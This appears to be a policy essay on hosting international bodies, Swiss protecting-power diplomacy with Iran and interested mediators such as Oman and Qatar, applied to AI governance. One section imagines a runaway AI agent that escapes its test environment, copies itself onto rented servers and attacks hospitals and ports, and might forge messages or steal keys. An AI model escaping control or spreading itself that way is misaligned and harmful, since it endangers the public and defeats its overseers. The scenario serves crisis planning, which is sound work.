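The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Its secretariat is in Vienna, but many of its meetings take place elsewhere, so its hosts can be compared. In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Britain refused visas to the Russian delegation for a session of the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly in Birmingham. Poland, which chaired the OSCE that year, kept Russian parliamentarians out of a meeting in Warsaw in November and Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, out of the annual ministerial meeting in Łódź in December.

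Austria admitted the Russian parliamentarians to Vienna in February 2023. Most of them were under European Union sanctions, and 81 parliamentarians from twenty countries had asked Austria to keep them out. The Ukrainian delegation travelled to Vienna but boycotted the sessions.

The Austrian government argued that its headquarters agreement left it no choice. The text published by the Austrian Parliament supports this, because it defines the OSCE as including the Parliamentary Assembly. EU travel bans also have an exception for states with such host duties. Britain was hosting a single session and had no permanent seat agreement with the OSCE. So the difference between Vienna and Birmingham may be due as much to Austria's treaty as to its neutrality.

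North Macedonia, a NATO member, let Lavrov attend the ministerial meeting in Skopje in 2023. Malta, whose constitution commits it to neutrality, admitted him to the 2024 meeting but barred his spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova. Whether a state is allied or neutral evidently does not determine which delegates it admits.

The American record shows that a written duty is not enough to protect a visitor when the host has its own quarrel with them. In Vienna the host had a clear duty and was not fighting the visitors, although it had joined the sanctions against them. An AI institution probably can't hope for better conditions than these. Its founders should therefore insist on a permanent agreement that names every organ, including technical committees, and hold sensitive meetings at the seat.

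### The duty to arbitrate

If a host breaks its promises, the organization can try to take it to arbitration. Section 21 of the 1947 agreement provides for three arbitrators. The Secretary-General names one, the American secretary of state names another, and these two choose the third. If they cannot agree, the president of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, chooses the third.

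The UN tried to use this procedure in 1988. The PLO had run an observer mission in New York since 1974, at the Assembly's invitation. In December 1987 Congress passed an Anti-Terrorism Act that barred the PLO from maintaining an office in the United States. The State Department had warned that closing the mission would violate the headquarters agreement. But in March 1988 the attorney general concluded that the new law required him to close it regardless of any treaty obligations, and he sued in a federal court in New York. The UN named its arbitrator, but the United States did not name one, arguing that arbitration would serve no useful purpose while the case was before its own courts.

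The General Assembly voted 143 to 0 to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. The judges had to decide whether there was a "dispute" under section 21, since the United States had hardly defended its conduct under the agreement. In *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (1988), they unanimously found that there was. They reasoned that a government cannot avoid arbitration by declining to argue, and that international law prevails over domestic law. They did not rule on whether closing the mission would be illegal, because the Assembly had not asked them. Judge Shigeru Oda pointed out that the UN would have gained more from asking whether Congress could override the treaty.

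The arbitration never took place. In June 1988 the American federal judge Edmund Palmieri ruled that Congress had not clearly intended to override the headquarters agreement, so the Act did not apply to the mission. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open. An independent domestic court saved it, which suggests examining a host's judges as closely as its foreign policy.

The case also exposed a drafting fault that an AI agreement could easily avoid. Under section 21, an outsider can appoint the third arbitrator but not the host's own, so a host can block the tribunal by not appointing one. A better clause would let an outside authority fill any vacancy after, say, thirty days. In Switzerland or Austria, too, a popular vote or a new parliamentary majority could override an agreement that the foreign ministry wanted to honour.

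### What happens when an organization moves

An organization can threaten to leave a host that treats it badly. In 1980, the International Court considered how an organization may leave its host. After Egypt made peace with Israel, Arab governments wanted to move the World Health Organization (WHO) regional office from Alexandria to Amman, in Jordan. Egypt's 1951 agreement with the WHO allowed either side to request a revision and, if a year of talks failed, to end the agreement with two years' notice. Members disagreed about whether this clause applied to moving the office.

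In the International Court of Justice's *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980), the judges looked beyond the clause to the general relationship between a host and its guest, which they described as one of cooperation and good faith. No one disputed that an organization may choose where to locate its offices. But the Court held that the WHO and Egypt had to consult each other on whether and how the office could move. If the WHO decided to leave, they had to negotiate an orderly transfer that did as little harm as possible to the WHO's work and Egypt's interests. The side that wanted the move also had to give reasonable notice, though the Court left the exact period to the parties. The office ultimately stayed in Egypt.

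These duties apply to both sides, so a host may not evict an organization overnight. At an AI testing facility, the host would have to maintain power and security while staff removed the machines and the model weights. "Reasonable notice" is a loose standard, though. Two years' notice, as in the Egyptian agreement, would be tolerable for an office but could outlast a generation of AI chips. A headquarters agreement should set a shorter timetable and require the host to let the organization export its equipment and verify that any data left behind is deleted.

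An advisory opinion does not bind the host state, and a determined host can act against it. In 2024, Israel withdrew from its 1967 agreement with UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that a later opinion of the Court protecting UN relief work did not fully address that withdrawal.

### What the rules would protect at an AI facility

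Suppose the host's police want to seize servers on which a neutral institution is testing an American model. The servers are as safe in law as UN files in New York if they are in the institution's own building, but if the institution rents capacity in a commercial data centre, the police could go to the owner. The institution could claim that the weights belong to its archives, but diplomats wrote the clauses protecting archives with paper in mind. The agreement with the host should therefore define archives to include weights, test logs and the contents of a machine's memory, and should list every remote site. Under a 2017 treaty, Luxembourg gives similar protection to Estonian government records, treating the Estonian servers in one of its data centres much like an embassy.

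A subpoena, an order to produce documents or testify, would fail against the institution in the host's courts. It could succeed elsewhere, because a headquarters agreement binds only the host and the organization. An American court could order a developer to hand over its own copy of the test results, and a Chinese court could question an employee of the institution who had returned to China. To prevent this, both countries would have to accept a treaty on the institution's immunities, as UN members did with the 1946 convention. If they extended that protection to whatever developers keep in their own offices, they would give up much of their power to regulate those developers.

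A headquarters agreement also would not help an inspector whom a rival refuses to admit to its own data centres. In September 2023, Iran withdrew permission for several experienced inspectors from the Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency, as its inspection agreement allowed. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly solves this problem by requiring members to state their objections to individual inspectors in advance and to give the accepted ones visas valid for at least two years, so that members cannot use paperwork to delay an urgent inspection. A verification agreement for AI could copy these rules, which would probably help inspections more than any choice of host state.

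Much of this protection depends on legal personality, the capacity to hold rights, own property and sign contracts in one's own name. A body without it may have to rent its servers through a government or a private foundation, and its immunities may be unclear. The OSCE has had this problem for decades because its members founded it through political commitments and never concluded a founding treaty. When they turned it from a conference into an organization in 1994, they expressly left its legal status unchanged, according to Simonet and Lüber (2017).

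The OSCE's secretariat told members in 2017 that uncertainty about the organization's legal standing had not stopped it from carrying out its mandates, according to an OSCE report. That June, the OSCE signed a headquarters agreement with Austria, which settled its legal standing there (OSCE (2017)). But one host's recognition cannot create rights in other countries. An AI body that grew out of a summit declaration could get legal protection for its building and bank account in Vienna or Geneva in the same way, and still have none for a laptop that one of its inspectors carried into the United States or China.

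## How does a protecting power carry messages between states at war?

Diplomatic law and the law on the treatment of war victims each provide for a protecting power, and they give it different tasks.

### Two legal bases

Article 45 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations applies when two states break off relations or one recalls its mission. The country where the embassy stands must protect the building, its contents and its archives, even during a war. The departing state may entrust the premises to a third state, and may do the same with its interests and citizens. The legal commentary *Breach of Relations and Protection of Interests* explains that the country where the embassy stands must find the third state acceptable in both cases.

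Article 46 covers a state that has no embassy in a country to begin with. Another state's embassy there may temporarily look after the unrepresented state's interests with the "prior consent" of the local government, as reprinted in South Africa's *Diplomatic Immunities and Privileges Act, 2001*. Neither article mentions carrying messages, which rests on custom and on whatever the three governments agree.

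The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians, make the protecting power a supervisor. Its delegates may visit prison camps and question prisoners without guards present, and the state holding the prisoners must notify it before putting one on trial. One side proposes a protecting power, which needs the enemy's consent, according to *Protecting powers*, a page by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). If the two sides cannot agree, the ICRC or another impartial humanitarian organization should step in. A 1977 protocol lets the ICRC try to break a deadlock by asking each side to list at least five acceptable states and looking for a name that appears on both lists.

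A warning about an AI accident would fall under the diplomatic mandate, which does not depend on a state of war.

### From request to working channel

The state that wants representation first finds a willing third country. Switzerland sometimes volunteers and sometimes waits for a request. The other state must then consent, and it can decline to answer. Switzerland signed an agreement to represent the United States in Venezuela, but Swissinfo reported that the mandate still needed approval from Nicolás Maduro's government. The mandate does not appear in the Swiss foreign ministry's December 2024 list.

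After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked Switzerland to represent it in Moscow. The Swiss were willing, but Russia refused. In August 2022 Ivan Nechaev, a Russian foreign ministry spokesman, said Switzerland had lost its neutral status by joining Western sanctions and could neither represent Ukraine nor mediate. The refusal deprived Ukraine of consular help in Russia but did not cut off communication between the two countries, which have since exchanged thousands of prisoners through direct contacts and other intermediaries.

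Even willing governments need time to set up a protecting power mandate. The United States broke relations with Iran on 7 April 1980, and the Swiss mandate began seventeen days later. Mexico broke relations with Ecuador on 5 April 2024, after Ecuadorian forces had entered its embassy, and Switzerland took on both countries' interests that June. Georgia cut relations with Russia within weeks of their war in August 2008, but the Swiss mandates began only on 13 December 2008 and 12 January 2009, according to a list in Swissinfo's *Adjusting to the changing face of conflicts*.

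The three governments also agree on how much the protecting power will do. In Tehran, Swiss diplomats handle passport applications and changes in civil status, and help Americans in trouble. Russia and Georgia each run and staff their own section under Swiss protection. Switzerland's mandate to represent Iran in Canada excludes consular services, according to the FDFA's *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980*.

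Of a protecting power's duties, custody of the embassy building is the easiest for a hostile government to ignore. Iranian students seized the American embassy in November 1979, and the authorities later turned it into a museum. Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations obliged Iran to protect the building and its archives, but Swiss diplomats could not enforce it. They represent American interests from a section of their own embassy.

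### The record in wartime

During the First World War, belligerents used protecting powers to send proposals to their enemies. In December 1916 Germany sent the Allies an offer of peace negotiations this way, and Switzerland delivered it in Rome. The Swiss foreign minister, Arthur Hoffmann, considered having his envoy make discreet soundings as well but decided against it, as the Swiss diplomat Raymond Probst recounts in a 1989 study of his country's good offices.

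Hoffmann was less careful six months later. In a coded telegram to the Swiss legation in Petrograd, he described the terms on which he believed Germany would make peace with Russia. A Swedish newspaper printed the full text in June 1917. Allied governments condemned him for helping their enemy, and he had to resign. He had written his own message instead of passing one on, and it had leaked through either his cipher or his staff.

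Switzerland's largest caseload came in the Second World War. By 1943–44 it held 219 mandates for 35 states, according to Swissinfo, though a later Swissinfo article gives the Swiss archive project Dodis's count of about 42 countries. Each mandate covered one country's interests in one other country, so a single state could account for several.

In August 1945, Swiss diplomats carried the terms of Japan's surrender between Tokyo and Washington. American monitors heard Japan's offer in a news agency broadcast before the official note arrived, but only the note committed the Japanese government.

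Nazi Germany's worst brutality was the exception for prisoners covered by the 1929 convention, and the historians Wylie and Crossland give Swiss diplomats and ICRC delegates much of the credit. The Soviet Union fought without a protecting power, and around three million of its soldiers died in German captivity. It is unclear how much of this difference was due to supervision, because the Nazis also singled out Soviet prisoners on ideological grounds, and the Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention.

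Warring states have rarely appointed anyone to the supervisory role since 1949. The usual count is five conflicts: Suez in 1956, Bizerte and Goa in 1961, India and Pakistan in 1971, and the Falklands in 1982. The number depends on how formal an appointment has to be, because in some of these conflicts a state that already held a diplomatic mandate continued under it. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* goes too far in claiming that no state has ever accepted the role. The ICRC now does most of the supervisory work.

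In the Falklands War, Switzerland represented Britain in Buenos Aires and Brazil represented Argentina in London. Each side had chosen a country it trusted, and the other side had accepted the choice. Switzerland and Brazil passed on information about prisoners and also military warnings. On 23 April 1982 Britain warned Argentina through the Swiss embassy that British forces would respond to any ship or aircraft that threatened their mission. On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* outside Britain's declared exclusion zone, killing 323 people. People disputed for years whether the warning covered such an attack, but nobody doubted that the Swiss had delivered it.

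Demand for diplomatic mandates fell after the Cold War. Switzerland had 24 in 1973 and six about forty years later. Daniel Trachsler, a Zurich security researcher, told Swissinfo that many states had restored relations, that more wars were internal, and that Swiss governments had been reluctant to take on new mandates in the late 1990s. By February 2026 the number had risen to eight, according to the Swiss FDFA.

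### The Swiss channel to Tehran

Switzerland's mandate to represent the United States in Iran is the best modern test of a protecting power in wartime, because the United States and Iran have twice gone to war during it. Its record is hard to judge because the Swiss disclose little. Philippe Welti, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran from 2004 to 2008, described their rule to Swissinfo as "a policy of confirming that we do have the mandate – nothing else". Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks, often by people who wanted the channel to look useful.

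Switzerland took on the mandate to represent American interests in Iran while Iran was holding American diplomats hostage, but Algeria mediated the agreement that freed them in January 1981.

In May 2003 the Swiss ambassador, Tim Guldimann, sent Washington an outline for a broad settlement between the United States and Iran and reported that senior Iranians had approved most of it. Richard Armitage, then the deputy secretary of state, later said that American officials could not tell which parts came from the Iranians and which from the ambassador. The Bush administration did not take up the proposal. It may have been unwilling to negotiate in any case, but doubt about who had written what made the proposal easy to dismiss.

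The channel's best-known success came in January 2020. On 3 January an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general, in Baghdad. *The Wall Street Journal* reported a week later that within hours Washington had sent a message through the Swiss asking Iran not to escalate. The message arrived by encrypted fax at the Swiss embassy, and the ambassador, Markus Leitner, delivered it by hand to the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, who responded angrily. On 8 January Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It then told Washington through the Swiss that its retaliation was over. More than a hundred Americans suffered brain injuries but none died, and Donald Trump did not strike back.

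The Swiss probably deserve some credit. Trump was threatening Iran on Twitter that week, and a private text allowed both governments to be more restrained than they were in public. But Iran had also warned the Iraqi government shortly before the missiles landed, and neither side seems to have wanted a full war, so the fact that the channel was useful doesn't show that it made them stop.

Swiss diplomats have also helped to free prisoners. The ambassador played a significant part in the release of two Americans in 2011, and the foreign ministry says its good offices contributed to a prisoner exchange in 2020, according to Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing* (2026). Switzerland had less success with a larger project, a payment system set up in 2020 to let companies sell food and medicine to Iran without breaching American sanctions,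 which processed only six deals in total.

### Two closures of the embassy

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Four days later, five Swiss embassy staff left Tehran for Turkmenistan. On 20 June the ambassador, Nadine Olivieri Lozano, and the other six Swiss staff drove to Azerbaijan, and the embassy closed. Local employees could no longer reach it safely. When the United States bombed Iranian targets on 22 June, and the two countries most needed a messenger, no Swiss diplomat was in Tehran. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) insisted that it could fulfil its mandate "regardless of location" and kept passing messages. The ambassador returned on 5 July, eleven days after a ceasefire was announced, according to the FDFA's *Switzerland reopens its embassy in Iran* (2025).

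The second closure was longer. The embassy had already cut its Swiss staff from fourteen to ten when war broke out on 28 February 2026. Two days later the ministry told Reuters that the channel worked in both directions but gave no details, as Farge (2026) reported in *U.S.-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says*. Four staff left on 3 March and the last six on 11 March, by land. The FDFA (2026) informed both governments, kept the channel open and continued to publish advice on its website for Americans in Iran.

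The ministry has not explained how it reaches Iranian officials without an embassy in Tehran. Presumably it can use Iran's embassy in Bern or secure calls. Either would be adequate for delivering a text, but the Swiss can no longer hand it to a particular minister and watch the reaction.

After the ceasefire of 8 April, four Swiss employees under a chargé d'affaires, a diplomat who stands in for the ambassador, returned to the embassy in Tehran in the week of 24 April. They were to assess whether it could reopen fully, and they could not yet offer consular services, according to the FDFA's *Swiss embassy in Tehran to gradually reopen* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Швейцария поддерживает контакты с США и Ираном, сообщил МИД страны* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesman, Pierre-Alain Eltschinger, confirmed on 3 August that Switzerland was in contact with all the countries involved, but would not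 discuss whether it might host further talks.

Nobody outside the governments knows how much the channel carried during the fighting. Daniel Möckli, head of the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, told Swissinfo that it was one of many between the two countries and might have lost some of its earlier momentum. The channel did not prevent either war. Pakistan, which looks after Iran's interests in Washington, brokered the framework agreement of June 2026, according to SRF's *Cassis hebt Schweizer Vermittlerrolle im Iran-Krieg hervor*. The Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, maintained that his diplomats had helped.

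Something similar had happened in 2023, when China brokered the deal that restored relations between Iran and Saudi Arabia. Switzerland had been the protecting power for both countries for years, but it was left out. Carrying messages between two governments evidently gives a state little influence over what they decide.

The mandate also has drawbacks for Switzerland. Franziska Roth, a Social Democratic senator, wants to give it up because she thinks it has made the government too gentle with Tehran and kept it from adopting some European sanctions. Roland Rino Büchel, of the Swiss People's Party, thinks the mandate is overrated and consists mostly of consular services, but he calls closing the channel "bad and pointless" (Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* (2026)). His view fits the public record best, because the channel is a small burden in quiet years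 and may have mattered a great deal in January 2020.

### A message about a runaway AI agent

Suppose countries A and B are at war, and Switzerland has represented A in B's capital for years. A company in A has built an AI agent, a model that can act on its own over many steps, to look for weaknesses in A's military networks. The agent escapes from its test environment, copies itself onto rented servers and breaks into any system it can reach, soon disrupting the software that runs B's ports and hospitals. B's cyber command sees an attack coming from A. A's government wants to tell B that it did not order one.

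**Consent.** The mandate already exists, so A does not need B's permission to send this message. The precedents suggest that without a mandate, A would have to wait between two weeks and several months, which is far too long. A could instead ask any country with embassies in both capitals to deliver a single note, since good offices require no treaty. But officials in B would then have to decide during an emergency whether to trust an unfamiliar messenger.

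A protecting power helps most with **authentication**. B needs to know that the message really comes from A's government, and it might reasonably suspect a forgery by a third country, or even by the agent, since AI systems can imitate a minister's voice and writing style. A Swiss ambassador handing over a text that Bern received from A's foreign ministry is much harder to fake than an email or a telephone call. The ambassador should deliver A's exact words in writing and add nothing. Otherwise B may wonder, as Armitage did, whose ideas it is reading.

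The two governments could strengthen this in peacetime by exchanging cryptographic keys through the Swiss. A would later sign its message with a private key, and B could check the signature in seconds. The ambassador's visit would guard against the agent having stolen the key.

**Delay.** In 2020 the first American message went out within hours, which is quick for diplomacy, but software can spread across thousands of machines in that time. State A would also have to find out what had happened, and then admit it, before it could send an explanation. Iran took three days to acknowledge that it had mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner on the night of its 2020 missile strikes, killing all 176 people on board.

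So the message would arrive too late to prevent the first damage, but it could still arrive before B retaliates, because governments often take days to choose a response. Iran took five days after Soleimani's death. A direct line between the two militaries would be faster, and A should use it if anyone still answers. The Swiss copy would then confirm that the call was genuine.

A message must also get from the foreign ministry to the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and the alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews. In the AI case, the ambassador's note must reach the people defending B's networks, and the Swiss cannot make B's ministries pass it on.

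B's engineers would need technical details as well as the message "This is an accident": the addresses of the servers that the agent controls, digital fingerprints of its files, the passwords it has stolen and any method of shutting it down. An ambassador can't check such a list or answer questions about it, and a summary could introduce errors, so A would have to send a complete file. B's engineers would hesitate to open a file from the enemy, so plain text, on paper if necessary, would be safer than a program. Every follow-up question and its answer would also have to pass through Bern.

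A also has a reason to leave details out. If the agent got in through a flaw that A's own spies use, a useful warning would reveal the flaw. The Swiss could offer a room in Geneva or a secure call so that engineers from both sides could talk directly, but both governments would have to agree to this separately.

**Belief** is the hardest part, because a government that had launched the attack deliberately would send the same message. Switzerland can vouch that A's government wrote the message but cannot know whether it is true. Sending it through Switzerland adds a little credibility, since a government caught lying would damage a channel it may need again, though it might risk lying anyway in a war that threatens its survival.

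B would have more reason to believe A if the message contained something a real attacker would not give away. A working shutdown method is the best example, because B can try it and see whether the damage stops. Evidence that the agent is also wrecking networks in A would help, although an attacker might accept some losses at home as cover. A could also suspend its other cyber operations against B for a day or two, so that B's analysts could distinguish the agent's activity from A's. The protecting power can carry the offer of a pause and the reply.

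The United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals, so they don't currently need a protecting power. If they closed those embassies, they would have to find a state that both accepted, probably when it would be hardest to agree on one. They could follow the method of the 1977 protocol by exchanging lists of acceptable states now. They could then agree with the chosen state on the keys, the format of an incident message and the names of the engineers who should receive it.

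## When do interested brokers such as Oman, Qatar and Norway succeed?

A protecting power should deliver messages without adding to them. Norway, Oman, Qatar and Pakistan usually do more when they bring enemies together. They suggest terms, argue with both sides and tell each side what they think the other will do. They are interested brokers because they have interests of their own, and often closer ties to one side. There is a serious argument that a mediator who wants only peace is useless for one important task, though many practitioners think a mediator must above all be impartial.

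### Why a warning from a neutral may fail

Governments sometimes end up at war because they doubt that an opponent will fight. A mediator who knows better could warn them. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) examines when they would believe the warning. It treats the warning as "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that carry no direct penalty, whether true or false. The opponent can't remove the doubt by saying that it will fight, because weak and determined governments both say so, to mediators as well as to each other. Kydd therefore assumed that the mediator has some information of its own, perhaps from spies, and worked out when it would report this honestly.

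Consider a simplified example with invented numbers. Country A can either push its claim in a dispute with country B or concede. Pushing is worth 60 points to A if B yields and −40 if B fights, while conceding is worth 20. If the chance of a fight is *p*, pushing is worth 60(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 60 − 100*p*, on average. This is more than 20 when *p* is below 0.4, so A should push in that case. A mediator privately receives a signal of whether B is weak or strong.

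| What A knows | Share of cases | Chance of a fight if A pushes | Average value of pushing | Value of conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its own estimate | All | 0.3 | 30 | 20 |
| The signal is "weak" | Two thirds | 0.1 | 50 | 20 |
| The signal is "strong" | One third | 0.7 | −10 | 20 |

Without a mediator, A pushes and faces a 0.3 chance of war. If A could learn the true signal, it would push after "weak" and concede after "strong". Its average result would rise from 30 to 40, and the chance of war would fall to about 0.07 (two thirds of 0.1).

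Now suppose the mediator cares only about preventing war. If A believes the mediator, it concedes when told "strong" and there is no war, but it pushes when told "weak", which leaves at least a 0.1 chance of war. The mediator will therefore say "strong" whatever its signal. A can work this out, so it ignores the warning, which may be true, and pushes. The chance of war stays at 0.3.

A mediator who shares A's interests has no reason to lie to A. After a weak signal, the mediator wants A to push, because pushing is worth 50 to A and conceding only 20. After a strong signal, pushing is worth −10, so the mediator wants A to concede and get 20. A can therefore believe the mediator when it advises restraint.

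However, the mediator's sympathy for A must outweigh its own fear of war. If it would lose more than 300 points in a war, a one-in-ten chance of war is an expected loss of more than 30 points. That exceeds the 30 points A gains by pushing, so the mediator will again say "strong" every time. In Kydd's full model, where A chooses from a range of offers, a mediator also needs more bias the more it would lose in a war. This is a problem for the Gulf states, which are within range of Iranian missiles. A mediator can also be too biased, because one that is "more royalist than the king" would play down real dangers to stop its friend from conceding anything.

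Kydd contrasts two historical warnings. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri replied. "The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 Russian officials told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Russia was friendly to Serbia, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms.

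Neither the Americans nor the Russians were neutral, so these cases are better evidence of the problems with a mediator who favours the opponent than with a neutral one. NATO had also been bombing Serbia for more than two months, which may have influenced Milošević more than what the Russians told him.

### Vouching for both sides

Kydd reached a different conclusion about bias in *The Honest Broker* (2005), when he studied a problem in which each side fears that the other will accept an agreement and then cheat. This is closer to the difficulty with a limit on AI training, where each government would worry most that the other was running a secret project.

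In this model each side gets 1 if both keep the agreement and 0 if both break it. If only one side breaks it, that side gets *b* and the other loses *a*. A side is trustworthy if its *b* is no more than 1, because it then gains nothing by breaking an agreement that the other side keeps. But even a trustworthy side may break the agreement if it doubts the other. With *b* at 0.5 and *a* at 1, it will keep the agreement only if it is at least two thirds sure that the other side will too. A mediator can help by privately telling each side whether the other is trustworthy.

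A mediator that only wants a deal will vouch for both sides, so neither will believe it. A mediator that favours side A can honestly warn A about side B, but it will vouch for A to B regardless of the facts. Both sides can believe a mediator only if it would rather have no deal than see either side cheat the other. A state is likely to have this preference if it wants a compromise on the disputed issue and would not suffer too much if the conflict continued. The published version, Kydd (2006), adds that a mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference. Established mediators such as Norway and Switzerland, which expect to be asked again, may therefore be more credible than the 2003 argument implies.

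Scholars disagree partly because they define neutrality differently. In Kydd's 2003 model, a mediator is unbiased if it does not care how the parties settle the issue. Rauchhaus, whose work Kydd discusses, calls a mediator neutral if its preferred outcome lies between the two sides' offers, and finds that such a mediator can be credible about a side's willingness to fight. The two results are compatible, since a mediator with a moderate stake in the outcome can be useful in a way that an indifferent one cannot.

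### The statistical evidence

The best-known evidence in favour of biased mediators comes from the peace researcher Isak Svensson. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson 2013) summarises his work on civil wars between 1989 and 2003, in which mediators who leaned towards the government were particularly good at getting a settlement. He argues that governments fear rebels will exploit the recognition and power they gain from a deal, and that rebels can ease this fear by accepting a mediator from the government's camp. Mediators who leaned towards the rebels had no effect on whether the parties signed.

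Biased mediators may also get better terms. In *Who Brings Which Peace?*, Svensson (2009) analyzed data from 124 peace agreements reached between 1989 and 2004 and found that biased mediators were more likely than neutral ones to secure power-sharing, outside security guarantees and provisions on justice. A patron takes care to protect its side, whereas a neutral mediator who mainly wants the war to end has a reason to hurry.

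Beber (2012) disputes this in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, arguing that biased mediators are relatively ineffective and that the states most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to volunteer. If so, we can learn little about who would have done best by comparing the mediators who did volunteer. His evidence on bias is qualitative, so it does not overturn Svensson's numbers, but selection is a real problem because mediators tend to get the disputes that the parties could not settle by themselves.

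Burcu Savun, another political scientist, argues that the difference between a mediator's ties to the two sides matters more than its ties to either one. Her distinction is useful for a state such as Qatar, which is close to Washington but has also had good relations with Tehran. Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, extended the idea to teams of mediators by measuring their combined bias. Almost half of the civil war mediation efforts between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator. Teams with a friend of each side were more likely to get an agreement, but only if the team was small. Larger teams risk sending mixed messages.

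Nearly all of this evidence comes from civil wars, in which a recognised government faces a weaker rebel group that wants recognition. Neither the United States nor China is in the rebels' position. The evidence on disputes between states is thinner. Gelpi, whose study Kydd cites, found that in crises from 1918 to 1988, a state challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was its own ally. This suggests that a mediator gets concessions from its friends, though powerful allies can also use threats and rewards that Norway and Oman lack.

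### Norway, Oman and Qatar before 2026

Norway's most famous success, the Oslo agreement between Israel and the PLO, began as a research project. In January 1993 Terje Rød-Larsen, who ran the Norwegian institute Fafo, arranged for two Israeli academics to meet Ahmed Qurei, a senior PLO official, at a country house in Sarpsborg. Fafo's studies of Palestinian living conditions provided cover. Israel could deny any involvement until May, when it sent the head of its foreign ministry. The Norwegians mostly stayed out of the room, but in August their foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, spent a night on the telephone settling the last points between Israel's foreign minister and the PLO leadership in Tunis. The two sides signed the agreement in Washington on 13 September.

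Norway's governing Labour Party had been close to Israel's for decades, and Norwegian diplomats also knew the PLO. The Norwegian historian Hilde Henriksen Waage has argued that Norway worked largely on Israel's terms because it could not pressure the stronger side. That fits Svensson's finding about mediators who lean towards governments. Norway gained prestige and access in Washington and gave up little, though its capital's name is now attached to a failed peace process.

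In the late 1980s Sweden mediated between the PLO and the United States, Israel's main supporter, and helped turn Washington into a peace broker. Svensson notes that many now consider this less famous effort a more lasting achievement than Oslo. A small neutral state can sometimes do most by bringing in a powerful state that is not neutral.

Oman had earned some trust from both Washington and Tehran by helping to free American hikers imprisoned in Iran before it opened a nuclear channel between the two governments. In July 2012 two American officials, Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, met Iranian officials in Muscat, Oman's capital, without much result. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a larger team there in March 2013. After Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election that June, the talks moved quickly, and much of the text drafted in them went into the interim nuclear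 agreement that Iran and six powers concluded in Geneva in November.

The Omani channel between the United States and Iran worked partly because few people knew of it. Barack Obama did not tell Israel about it until September 2013. The channel reduced the risk of war across the Strait of Hormuz and earned Oman much credit in Washington, but it risked angering Saudi Arabia, which distrusted any American deal with Iran. Oman's role also depended on both governments being willing to compromise, as they were by the end of 2013.

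Qatar took a larger public risk when, with American approval, it let the Taliban open an office in Doha in June 2013. The Taliban raised the flag of their former government there, and Afghan President Hamid Karzai suspended talks with the Americans in protest. The office formally closed, but the envoys stayed. Qatar worked through them to arrange a prisoner exchange in 2014 and hosted the talks that led to the American withdrawal agreement of February 2020. The Afghan government was not a party to that agreement and fell to the Taliban eighteen months later, so Qatar had helped the United States leave the war but had not brought peace to Afghanistan.

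Qatar benefited from hosting armed movements. It helped to evacuate tens of thousands of people from Kabul in 2021 and became the protecting power for the United States in Afghanistan. But hosting these movements also exposed it to accusations of supporting terrorism, which Saudi Arabia and three other Arab governments gave as a reason for cutting ties in 2017.

Mediating harmed Qatar much more directly in September 2025, when Israel attacked Doha. Israel tried to kill Hamas leaders who were discussing an American ceasefire proposal for Gaza. They survived, but five other Hamas members and a Qatari security officer died. Donald Trump then had Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, apologise to Qatar by telephone, and signed an order promising to treat any armed attack on the country as a threat to American security. Qatar went back to mediating and helped to secure a Gaza ceasefire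 in October. Another attacker later struck Qatar despite the American promise.

### The Iran war

On 27 February 2026 Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, was in Washington trying to close a nuclear deal between the United States and Iran. According to *A New Mediator*, Rizzo-Banks's analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute, he announced unprecedented progress, and Iran had reportedly offered more than it gave up in the 2015 nuclear agreement. The United States and Israel attacked Iran early the next morning.

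Kydd's work on trust suggests one reason why Albusaidi's assurances had so little effect. Oman had much to lose from a war next door, so it might have praised Iran's offer whether or not Iran meant to honour it. Washington may also have decided to attack already, in which case no mediator would have made a difference. Oman then condemned the attack and congratulated Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. Rizzo-Banks thinks Oman's public criticism almost certainly annoyed the White House and helped to sideline Oman.

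Iran retaliated against all six Gulf monarchies, including its usual intermediaries, Oman and Qatar. Pakistan took their place. It borders Iran, has good relations with both the Iranian and American governments, and its army chief, Asim Munir, can speak directly to Trump. It also had strong reasons to want the war to end, because a defence pact signed with Saudi Arabia in September 2025 could have drawn it into the fighting, and successful mediation would raise its standing in the region. In April Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced a ceasefire. A few days later the American vice president, JD Vance, met Iran's parliamentary speaker in Islamabad, but they made no progress towards a permanent settlement.

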